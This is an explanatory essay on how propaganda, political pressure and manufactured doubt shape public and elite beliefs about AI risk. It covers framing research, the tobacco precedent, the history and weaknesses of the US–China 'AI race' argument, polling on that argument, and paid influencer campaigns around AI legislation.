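# How propaganda and political pressure shape what people think about AI risk

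## What propaganda and political pressure are, and how they can shape beliefs about AI danger

People who study, build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about its main dangers and how far those dangers should slow its development. Some worry most about harms that already occur, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. Others worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one founding text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group which warns that AI smarter than people could wipe out humanity, wants governments to halt development together or limit it strictly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem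 and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which works with marginalised communities, sets both forecasts aside and defends the right to refuse harmful systems now. These three texts represent the most sharply opposed positions better than the views between them, and many people fear both present harms and catastrophe.

Laws and money depend on which beliefs about AI danger prevail. A legislator who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely may vote to require licenses for the most capable systems or to delay them, while one who thinks it is far-fetched may leave those systems alone or focus on privacy and discrimination instead. Frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) therefore have reason to care what the public, legislators and experts believe, as do their investors, governments,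 campaign groups and foreign states.

Propaganda is organised messaging meant to move opinion towards the sender's ends, whether its content is true or false. In everyday speech the word is an accusation, but in this neutral sense a health ministry that buys advertisements with accurate figures on drink-driving is making propaganda. So are a campaign group that hires a firm to spread warnings about AI and a company that hires the same firm to spread reassurance. The speakers may be sincere. A sponsor can look for people who already hold the opinion it wants to spread and pay for their advertising or airtime. The audience then hears that opinion more often than it otherwise would, even though nobody has lied.

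Political pressure is the use of office, money, law or employment to penalize some statements and reward others, and it can work without any message to the public. For example, a minister might dismiss an official over an unwelcome report, or a donor might threaten to fund a legislator's opponent.

Propaganda and pressure can change what people believe, what they are willing to say, and what evidence they can see. One campaign may do all three, but evidence of one effect is not evidence of the others. For example, a company may silence a critic without persuading anyone.

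### Changing what people believe

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others are less noticeable, which can change beliefs without adding any facts. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) lists four things a communicator can do this way: define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Its example is American news during the Cold War, when journalists treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

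Journalists can also present a new AI model in different ways. One may report it as a move in a contest between nations, another as a consumer product that could harm children, and a third as a step towards machines nobody controls. All three reports may be accurate, but their readers will think of quite different remedies.

Entman's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described that same option as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it, so the wording alone changed which option most people chose.

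What a communicator leaves out can matter as much as what they say. Entman recounts that before the Gulf War, American journalists presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. Leading politicians did not argue for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news. Few people supported an option they never heard about, so politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

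Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence anyone, because readers have settled ideas of their own. A firm believer in civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even if a pollster asked about it purely as a matter of public health. The disease experiment is also a limited guide to politics because its subjects saw one wording at a time, whereas people who follow the news about AI hear rival ones.

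Many people have no time to study AI, so they borrow an opinion. An elite cue is a signal from a party or leader that followers use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar issue. The political scientist John Zaller modeled this process in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, and Magazinnik's MIT lecture *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* sets out the steps. In this model, people who follow an issue closely receive more messages about it. People resist messages that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. What they have thought about most recently comes to mind first, and they answer a pollster's question by averaging over whatever comes to mind.

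If the model is right, opinion on AI risk should be easy to change and hard to measure. As long as few voters know where their party stands on the issue, few have grounds to resist a message about it, so reassuring and alarming messages may both persuade the same people. A poll taken the week after a frightening news story may reflect the story more than any lasting view. Once party leaders take sides, the voters who follow politics most closely should be the first to divide along party lines.

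*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012), published twenty years after the book, found that last pattern in American survey data from 2008. Republicans and Democrats disagreed most where they were best informed, on issues from global warming to health insurance. Zaller conceded that independent reasoning could produce the same pattern. He also withdrew part of his original claim. He saw very strong evidence in the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's research that presidents can change the positions their supporters state, and evidence that those supporters give these adopted positions little weight when they vote: "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it."

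Voters can also influence politicians. In 1963, John F. Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls did not show that the public felt so strongly, but Zaller thinks Kennedy may have been right. Politicians often act on such guesses about what the public will come to want. A senator who warns about AI may be following voters, so agreement between them does not show who influenced whom.

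### Changing what people will say

Political pressure can change public debate without changing anyone's private beliefs. In her 1974 article *The Spiral of Silence*, the German pollster Noelle-Neumann assumed that people fear isolation more than being wrong. In her account, they watch which opinions are gaining ground and speak up if they think their side is winning, but go quiet if they think it is losing. The winning opinion then sounds more common than it is, which silences more of its opponents. She defined public opinion as the opinion people can voice "without fear of sanctions". AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence* traces the theory to a puzzle in the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions while expectations about the winner shifted sharply.

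Noelle-Neumann tested the idea by asking West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of the 229 who welcomed this said they would join the conversation, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. The larger group was less willing to talk, and the gap appeared both among people interested in politics and among people who were not. Two minorities were exceptions. Opponents of the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were at least as ready to talk as the majorities against them. She suggested that a long struggle can leave a hard core who have grown used to isolation. The survey measured only what people said they would do in an imagined situation, and those who welcome a change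 may simply be more talkative. The figures therefore fit the theory but don't establish that fear of isolation was the cause.

In an AI company, that fear could stop an engineer from saying that they expect a catastrophe, or that they find the idea ridiculous, if their colleagues think the opposite.

To withhold a view one holds because stating it seems costly is self-censorship. The economist Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, studied people who go further and publicly take a position they do not privately hold, which he called preference falsification. He wrote a person's choice as a sum:

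V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

Here x is the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and y is the position they take in public. R stands for the rewards and punishments that y brings, and N for the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the gap between x and y grows. People choose the y that maximizes the total, V. R rises with the number of other people who support the position. An employer who threatens to fire someone for a statement lowers R for that statement but does not change x.

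When people's willingness to speak depends on how many others have spoken, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose ten employees privately think their company's AI system is dangerous. The first will say so regardless of what the others do, the second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth. All ten end up speaking. But if the second employee waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first speaks, even though nobody's opinion of the system has changed.

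Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure, and even his opponent Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

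Hidden opinion is hard to observe, which is a problem for the theory. A quiet workforce may be frightened or content. Anyone who claims that a silent majority inside AI companies is alarmed, or is bored by others' alarm, needs separate evidence, such as anonymous surveys or what people say after they leave.

### Changing what evidence exists

Even people who think for themselves and speak freely can weigh only the evidence that somebody has produced and published. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008), a collection of essays on ignorance, describes three ways it comes about. Sometimes nobody has found out yet, sometimes researchers neglected the question because they were studying another, and sometimes somebody works to keep others from knowing. Manufactured doubt is an example of the third, in which somebody deliberately creates uncertainty about a harm to delay action on it.

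American cigarette makers are the classic case. In 1950, researchers published solid evidence that smoking was dangerous, and the popular press soon reported it. According to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of nearly all the major manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953 and decided to fight the evidence through public relations. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John W. Hill, a public relations man, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers.

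The committee went on to fund hundreds of millions of dollars of research, which let the companies say they were studying the problem. Most of it was basic biochemistry, and very little, Proctor and Schiebinger report, had anything to do with smoking. Meanwhile, the companies' lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, sent hundreds of thousands of doctors a newsletter that included an article titled "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" and blamed lung cancer on viruses, air pollution and keeping birds.

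Internal tobacco industry papers show that companies meant to create doubt about the harms of smoking. "Doubt is our product," someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, calling it the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. In a 1972 memorandum quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute described a nearly twenty-year-old strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The historians Galison and Proctor regard the industry's call for more research as an especially effective form of denial, because companies could make that call in the name of science.

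It is harder to establish how much doubt the campaign produced. In 1966, two years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, a Harris poll found that fewer than half of American adults regarded smoking as a major cause of lung cancer. We can't tell from the poll how much of that ignorance the industry caused, because there was no comparable public that the campaign hadn't reached. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a legal settlement dissolved the industry's research bodies in 1998, and a 2006 court ruling barred the US companies from re-creating them. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the tobacco campaign as a playbook that others later adopted, and *Social Studies of Science and denialism* describes it the same way.

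The tobacco precedent fits AI only in part. The case against cigarettes rested on evidence from people who were already ill, and the manufacturers knew more than they admitted. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so much of the uncertainty about catastrophic risk is genuine, and a company that asks for more research may want the answer. Whistleblowers and lawsuits exposed internal documents that let historians be sure the tobacco companies manufactured doubt deliberately. The same charge against an AI company would also need evidence of intent. Some critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies advertise the danger of their products. Funders can also skew the evidence without meaning to deceive. A foundation that pays for studies of catastrophe draws researchers away from present harms, and a company that pays them to improve its products may draw them away from both subjects.

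### What a motivated speaker's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and someone with a stake in the answer says that it is safe. All the numbers here are invented. This speaker calls a system safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous. Picture 100 systems, 20 of them dangerous. The speaker calls 76 of the 80 safe systems safe, and 16 of the 20 dangerous ones as well. Of 92 reassurances, 16 are wrong:

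(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 17%

The listener's belief should fall only from 20% to about 17%. Another speaker calls safe systems safe 90% of the time and dangerous ones safe 20% of the time. That makes 72 correct reassurances and 4 wrong ones:

(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

The same sentence is much stronger evidence when it comes from the candid speaker, because whether they say it depends far more on the facts. The motivated speaker may believe every word, but the listener learns little because the speaker would probably have offered the reassurance anyway. Alarm from a motivated speaker is weak evidence for the same reason. The last row of the table describes someone with a stake in systems being seen as dangerous, who calls 95% of dangerous systems dangerous and 80% of safe ones too.

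| Speaker | Listener's belief in danger after "safe" | After "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake in reassurance | 17% | 50% |
| Candid | 5% | 67% |
| Has a stake in alarm | 6% | 23% |

Speakers who go against their own interest deserve the most notice. A warning from the speaker with a stake in reassurance should raise the belief from 20% to 50%. A sponsor gains by staying hidden, because a listener who mistakes the motivated speaker for the candid one ends at 5% when the evidence supports 17%. The number of speakers can also mislead. If ten speakers with this same bias each reached a verdict independently and all said "safe", a belief of about 4% would be justified, but if all ten read out one sponsor's script, the belief should be 17%, the same as after hearing one speaker.

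Real listeners do not know these percentages and have to guess them from a speaker's record and interests. They can also check the argument itself, and if it relies on a test result that outsiders can repeat, they do not have to take anyone's word for it.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Anyone who suspects propaganda or pressure over AI risk, in either direction, can ask the following.

1. Who paid? Salaries, grants and campaign donations count as well as advertising fees.
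2. Did the sponsor disclose its role to the people who received the message? A filing that reporters dig out a year later does not help the original audience.
3. Was the claim accurate? Neither a paid source nor an unpaid one settles this.
4. Would the speaker have said it anyway? Statements from before the money arrived are the best guide. Even a speaker who has not changed position may owe the sponsor a larger audience.
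5. Did anyone's belief change? Spending and view counts measure effort and reach. A legislator who switches a vote after a threat may believe just what he believed before, and so may an employee who falls silent. To show a change of belief, researchers need to question the same people before and after, or compare people who saw the message with similar people who did not.

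## The argument that caution would let China win

American companies, officials and legislators have argued since at least 2018 that regulating AI would help China. The full argument has four steps:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI.
2. Whoever gets there first gains lasting dominance over the other.
3. Safety rules slow American developers more than Chinese ones.
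4. Chinese dominance would be worse than the harms the rules might prevent.

If all four steps are true, safety rules are more dangerous than the AI they restrain. The first three are empirical, although the second is a forecast that nobody can check yet. The fourth is partly a value judgement, because people can agree on what a Chinese victory would bring and still disagree about how bad it would be. *China won't win the AI race* raises that question for readers who take the answer for granted.

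The size of each effect matters too. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by c and raises the chance of lasting Chinese dominance by w, and let C and W stand for how bad those outcomes would be. Leaving other costs aside, the rule does more harm than good only if

w × W > c × C

As an invented example, a rule might cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% but raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 10% to 12%. That rule would be a mistake only if Chinese dominance were more than half as bad as catastrophe. Politicians seldom make this comparison. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about this the next day, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the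 need to check AI development*).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety, while a country with little or no lead cannot. On this view, racing makes AI safer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this only works if the leading country chooses to use its lead that way, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. They add that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn. Their main objection is that the argument assumes the winner will control what it builds. If nobody can control a system far more intelligent than people, both countries lose no matter which one builds it first.

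### From China's 2017 plan to the White House

Much of this account of the argument's history comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article based on the academic paper *When the chips are down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim posted in April 2026. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on catastrophic risk, and an attack on the race argument suits that cause. But the article also criticizes two research groups that the same foundation funded under its old name, Open Philanthropy, listing them among those who pushed the Biden administration towards the race story.

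In 2017, China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which immediately drew attention in American defence and technology circles. The same year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement, but Altman's alleged claim went well beyond the published plan, which set a goal for an industry and did not announce a crash programme.

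In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He was talking about privacy rules, before Congress paid much attention to catastrophic risk. Academics were already uneasy about this kind of argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned that a race, whether real or only talked about, makes precautions and cooperation less likely.

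The National Security Commission on AI gave the story official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the industry. The commission said China's progress "should concern all Americans" and recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular, and about what it might do if it reached AGI first. Axios reporters recalled in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials brought every background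 conversation back to China, and summarized the officials' message as "nothing else matters", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. Wang made the argument openly. Readers could see who was speaking, and he had told a House subcommittee much the same before. But he also ran Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and his business would gain if readers agreed.

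In February 2025, the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's March submission (Lehane, 2025) mentions China more than thirty times, by Transformer's count, and cites the rivalry in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI also warned that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing", in a statement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025). Anthropic and Google also wrote about competition, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At a Senate hearing in May called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and that European-style rules would only burden developers.

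The White House published the plan in July 2025. Its first sentence says the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The next sentences, which Asia Times quotes, say that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits, and compare the contest to the space race. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and discouraging state AI laws. Trump had already made global dominance in AI official policy in an executive order that January, so the opening line doesn't show OpenAI's influence. Lehane's submission for the company quotes the order on its first page, and was at least partly repeating the president's words back to him.

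In May 2026, Trump used this argument against an executive order his staff had drafted, under which AI companies could voluntarily share new models with the government before release, as Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) explains. The White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, according to Lawfare. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. This may have been his real reason, or only the easiest one to defend in public. A source told Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had all spoken to him in the hours before the cancellation. Sacks sees the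 contest with China as potentially existential, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Musk publicly denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

### One premise, opposite policies

People who agree that there is a race have drawn different conclusions from it. Biden's officials concluded that America should keep its best chips away from China. Amodei agreed, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Sacks sided with Nvidia because he would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. He defined victory as a world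 that runs on American technology. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China with conditions.

The two camps mean different things by winning. If it means reaching AGI first, it is absurd to sell chips to China, but if it means gaining market share, it is absurd not to. Several of Trump's officials doubt that AGI is close, including Sriram Krishnan, who has called the idea "a distraction". Each definition also suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia earns money from exports and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want more chips.

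The evidence on whether the controls hold China back is inconclusive. In a Johns Hopkins University debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as saying that money had never been its problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was well placed to know and was admitting a weakness, but he also had an interest in getting the bans lifted. By contrast, Phenomenal World (2025) judges the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power.

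The race premise alone does not settle what a government should do about chips or safety rules. Amodei has used it to argue for export controls and has also asked the industry to slow down. Those positions are compatible if the controls protect a lead and the slowdown gives up part of it.

### Is China racing?

"Race" can mean that China's government is trying to dominate America by reaching AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) first. It can also just mean that Chinese companies compete hard and might overtake American ones. There is little evidence for the first claim.

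China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is meant to spread AI through existing industries, boost the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The government has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a state drive for AGI by the American method would need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption, and robots and other physical applications. Zhipu, a leading Chinese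 developer, has also raised far less money than OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing combined, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the stronger race story a "dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues add that some people who promote the story probably believe it.

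A good reply to this is that published plans are weak evidence about a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues limit their own claim to how China talks and behaves in public. Goals also change, and a country short of chips has reason to talk about other goals until it gets more chips. More importantly, companies can race without orders from their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and their companies are close behind America's. Tran (2025), citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Sacks has put China three to six months behind. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, sees two real races at once, one among a handful of companies and another between the superpowers. The fear that America will be overtaken therefore does not depend on what Beijing intends, because Chinese companies could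 do it themselves.

I find that reply persuasive on the first step of the argument, but it causes trouble for the second.

If Chinese developers can catch up within months, whoever finishes first may be ahead only for months. *The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 study from the Austrian institute oiip, describes open models repeatedly closing the gap with the best ones in about that time. A short lead becomes lasting dominance only if AI starts to improve itself so fast near the end of the race that a few months are decisive. Some researchers expect this. Others, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, think espionage or military countermeasures would wipe out the advantage. Officials who dismiss AGI as a distraction can't easily argue that AI will improve this suddenly. Without that argument, they are describing a commercial contest, in which a country can fall behind for a year and still regain the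 lead.

One problem with the third step is that China regulates AI too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia AI, cautioned senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". American rules handicap American companies only to the extent that they delay them more than Chinese rules delay Chinese companies. The step also depends on America slowing down alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, has called for the two countries to slow down together. That would remove the handicap, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and Rendall and colleagues treat it as an open question whether states would accept the monitoring.

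Talk of a race could also help to start one. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. She heard a Chinese participant at a meeting say that its first line made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails, though this is a single remark, reported second-hand. Chinese appeals for restraint, such as an opinion piece against an AI "arms race" in the state newspaper China Daily, also deserve some caution, because China would gain most if the leading country slowed down.

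### What the public makes of it

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment, published in 2019, on how Americans respond to the race argument. All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people. All participants then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if that worsened the arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

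People weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so most did not see a choice between them. The official's call to stay ahead changed little. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by 27%. The Hawking article warned of the same war and did not have that effect, so the results do not establish that warnings work and appeals to rivalry don't. The experiment also could not show how the idea of a race affects opinion, because the researchers had given that idea to everyone, including the comparison group.

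Later polls show that many Americans want their country to lead in AI, at least when they aren't asked to give anything up for it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people that spring to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. About 37% gave it a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. RAND, which paid for the survey from its own income and donations, concluded that the public seemed to regard winning the race as a top national priority. The survey doesn't show that, because people did not have to rank leadership against anything else.

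Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. US leadership in AI was extremely or very important to 43%, somewhat important to 34%, and not too important or not at all important to 22%. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54% to 34%, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30. The party gap is consistent with Republicans taking their cue from Trump, but they may already have cared more about national strength. Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China and 33% were not sure. Trump's claim that "we're leading China" has evidently not persuaded most people, even Republicans, of whom 17% said the United States was more advanced.

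Poll answers look different when the question includes a trade-off. In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose the rules, even if that meant potentially ceding the lead. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. Yet in the company's March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters, majorities had also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz works for the company and names no outside sponsor for either poll.

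These results do not contradict each other, because a person can want America to lead and still want something else more. The wording of the forced choice also matters. Voters were asked to assume the disputed third step, that rules could "potentially" lose America its lead, and the word "potentially" makes the sacrifice look small. The question doesn't name any particular rule, so each voter can imagine a sensible one. Voters who think China is already ahead may feel that they have no lead to give up. A question about a specific licensing scheme that would let China overtake America in two years might well produce a different majority.

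*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported in March on a poll that found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll. Its members want protection from AI companies that train on their work, so they had a reason to ask about copyright and to publicise the answer. The numbers could still be right, and Change Research found something similar without a sponsor of that kind. But the finding compares support for separate opinions, and people who held both did not have to choose between them.

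None of the polls from 2025 and 2026 had a comparison group, so they cannot show whether the race argument changes minds.

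## Paid advertising, hired influencers and claims about AI bills

Alexandr Wang signed his newspaper advertisement about the AI war with China, but many sponsors prefer to have someone else speak for them. American rules on political money make that easy.

An issue campaign promotes a position instead of a candidate. The money often goes from a donor to a nonprofit, then to a marketing agency, and finally to someone with an audience. Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not have to name their donors publicly, so people call their political spending dark money. The agency does not have to publish its client list, and the creator may label a video as an advertisement without saying whose it is. A viewer who sees a parent cooking dinner and talking about AI may therefore not know who paid for the video.

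There are ordinary reasons to work this way. Agencies know which creators reach which audiences, and donors to unpopular causes may fear harassment.

### Build American AI

Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and they must name their donors. Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Leading the Future had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025. It is unknown whether any company or executive also gave to the nonprofit directly.

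Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reports that Leading the Future began in October 2025 with a plan to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. The group wanted federal regulation of AI in place of state rules. Its heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that it would highlight what AI offers workers and challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". In November it launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would preempt, or override, state laws. Newsio (2025), reposting a CNBC story, adds that the campaign would organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week.

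In Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026), the group said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" by February 2026. It did not mention that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the advertisements that collected most of the names, or about a dollar per name. Transformer worked out the cost from Google's and Meta's advertising data. The people on the list appear to be real, but giving an email address to "beat China" is a small commitment. Some may also have misunderstood what they were supporting. One advertisement read "Congress must act now", which sounds like a demand for regulation, but in its template letter the group asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". The group had not published any details of the national standard it wanted, and its representatives did not address Transformer's questions.

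Taylor Lorenz revealed the influencer campaign in Wired in May 2026. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises her report. In the first phase, creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. Some labelled these posts as advertisements but did not always make clear who was paying. In the second phase, agencies asked creators to warn that China's progress in AI threatened American jobs, privacy and national security. In the suggested scripts, creators made these points while cooking or looking after children.

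*The Influence Machine*, a critical newsletter essay, names the agency as SM4, which in April 2026 offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video. Build American AI supplied the brief, and one of its sample scripts ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-leaning audiences, particularly women who post about family life. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied. Followers of a left-leaning parenting account might have discounted the message if they had known that.

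Supporters of the campaign's message are right that competition with China is real. The scripts misled mainly by leaving out that American AI could also put people out of work and expose their data. A viewer who heard only the script would associate those dangers with China. Some creators turned the money down because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their family videos political. Some who accepted may have agreed with the whole script, but it is hard to tell because the sponsor supplied the words.

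In June, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of Model Republic, an outlet run by a watchdog group critical of AI companies, alleged that Build American AI also ran fake accounts on X (Jackson and Totoni, 2026, *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*). If true, this would be worse than paying creators for unlabelled advertisements, because a creator is at least a real person who can refuse.

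Build American AI was not the only sponsor. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording can come from a shared script or from people copying each other. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* provided better evidence by tracing the links in such posts. The links took readers to an article through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators by the click or sign-up. More than 80 influencers had used these links in at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most gave no sign of being paid, though one labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

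The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they don't show who hired it. Many of the promoted articles defended the sale of Nvidia chips to China or attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". Nvidia gained from some of these articles, but that doesn't prove it paid to promote them. Three of the articles took a cautious view of AI, so people who favor caution may also have paid for hidden promotion. Urban Legend declined to comment.

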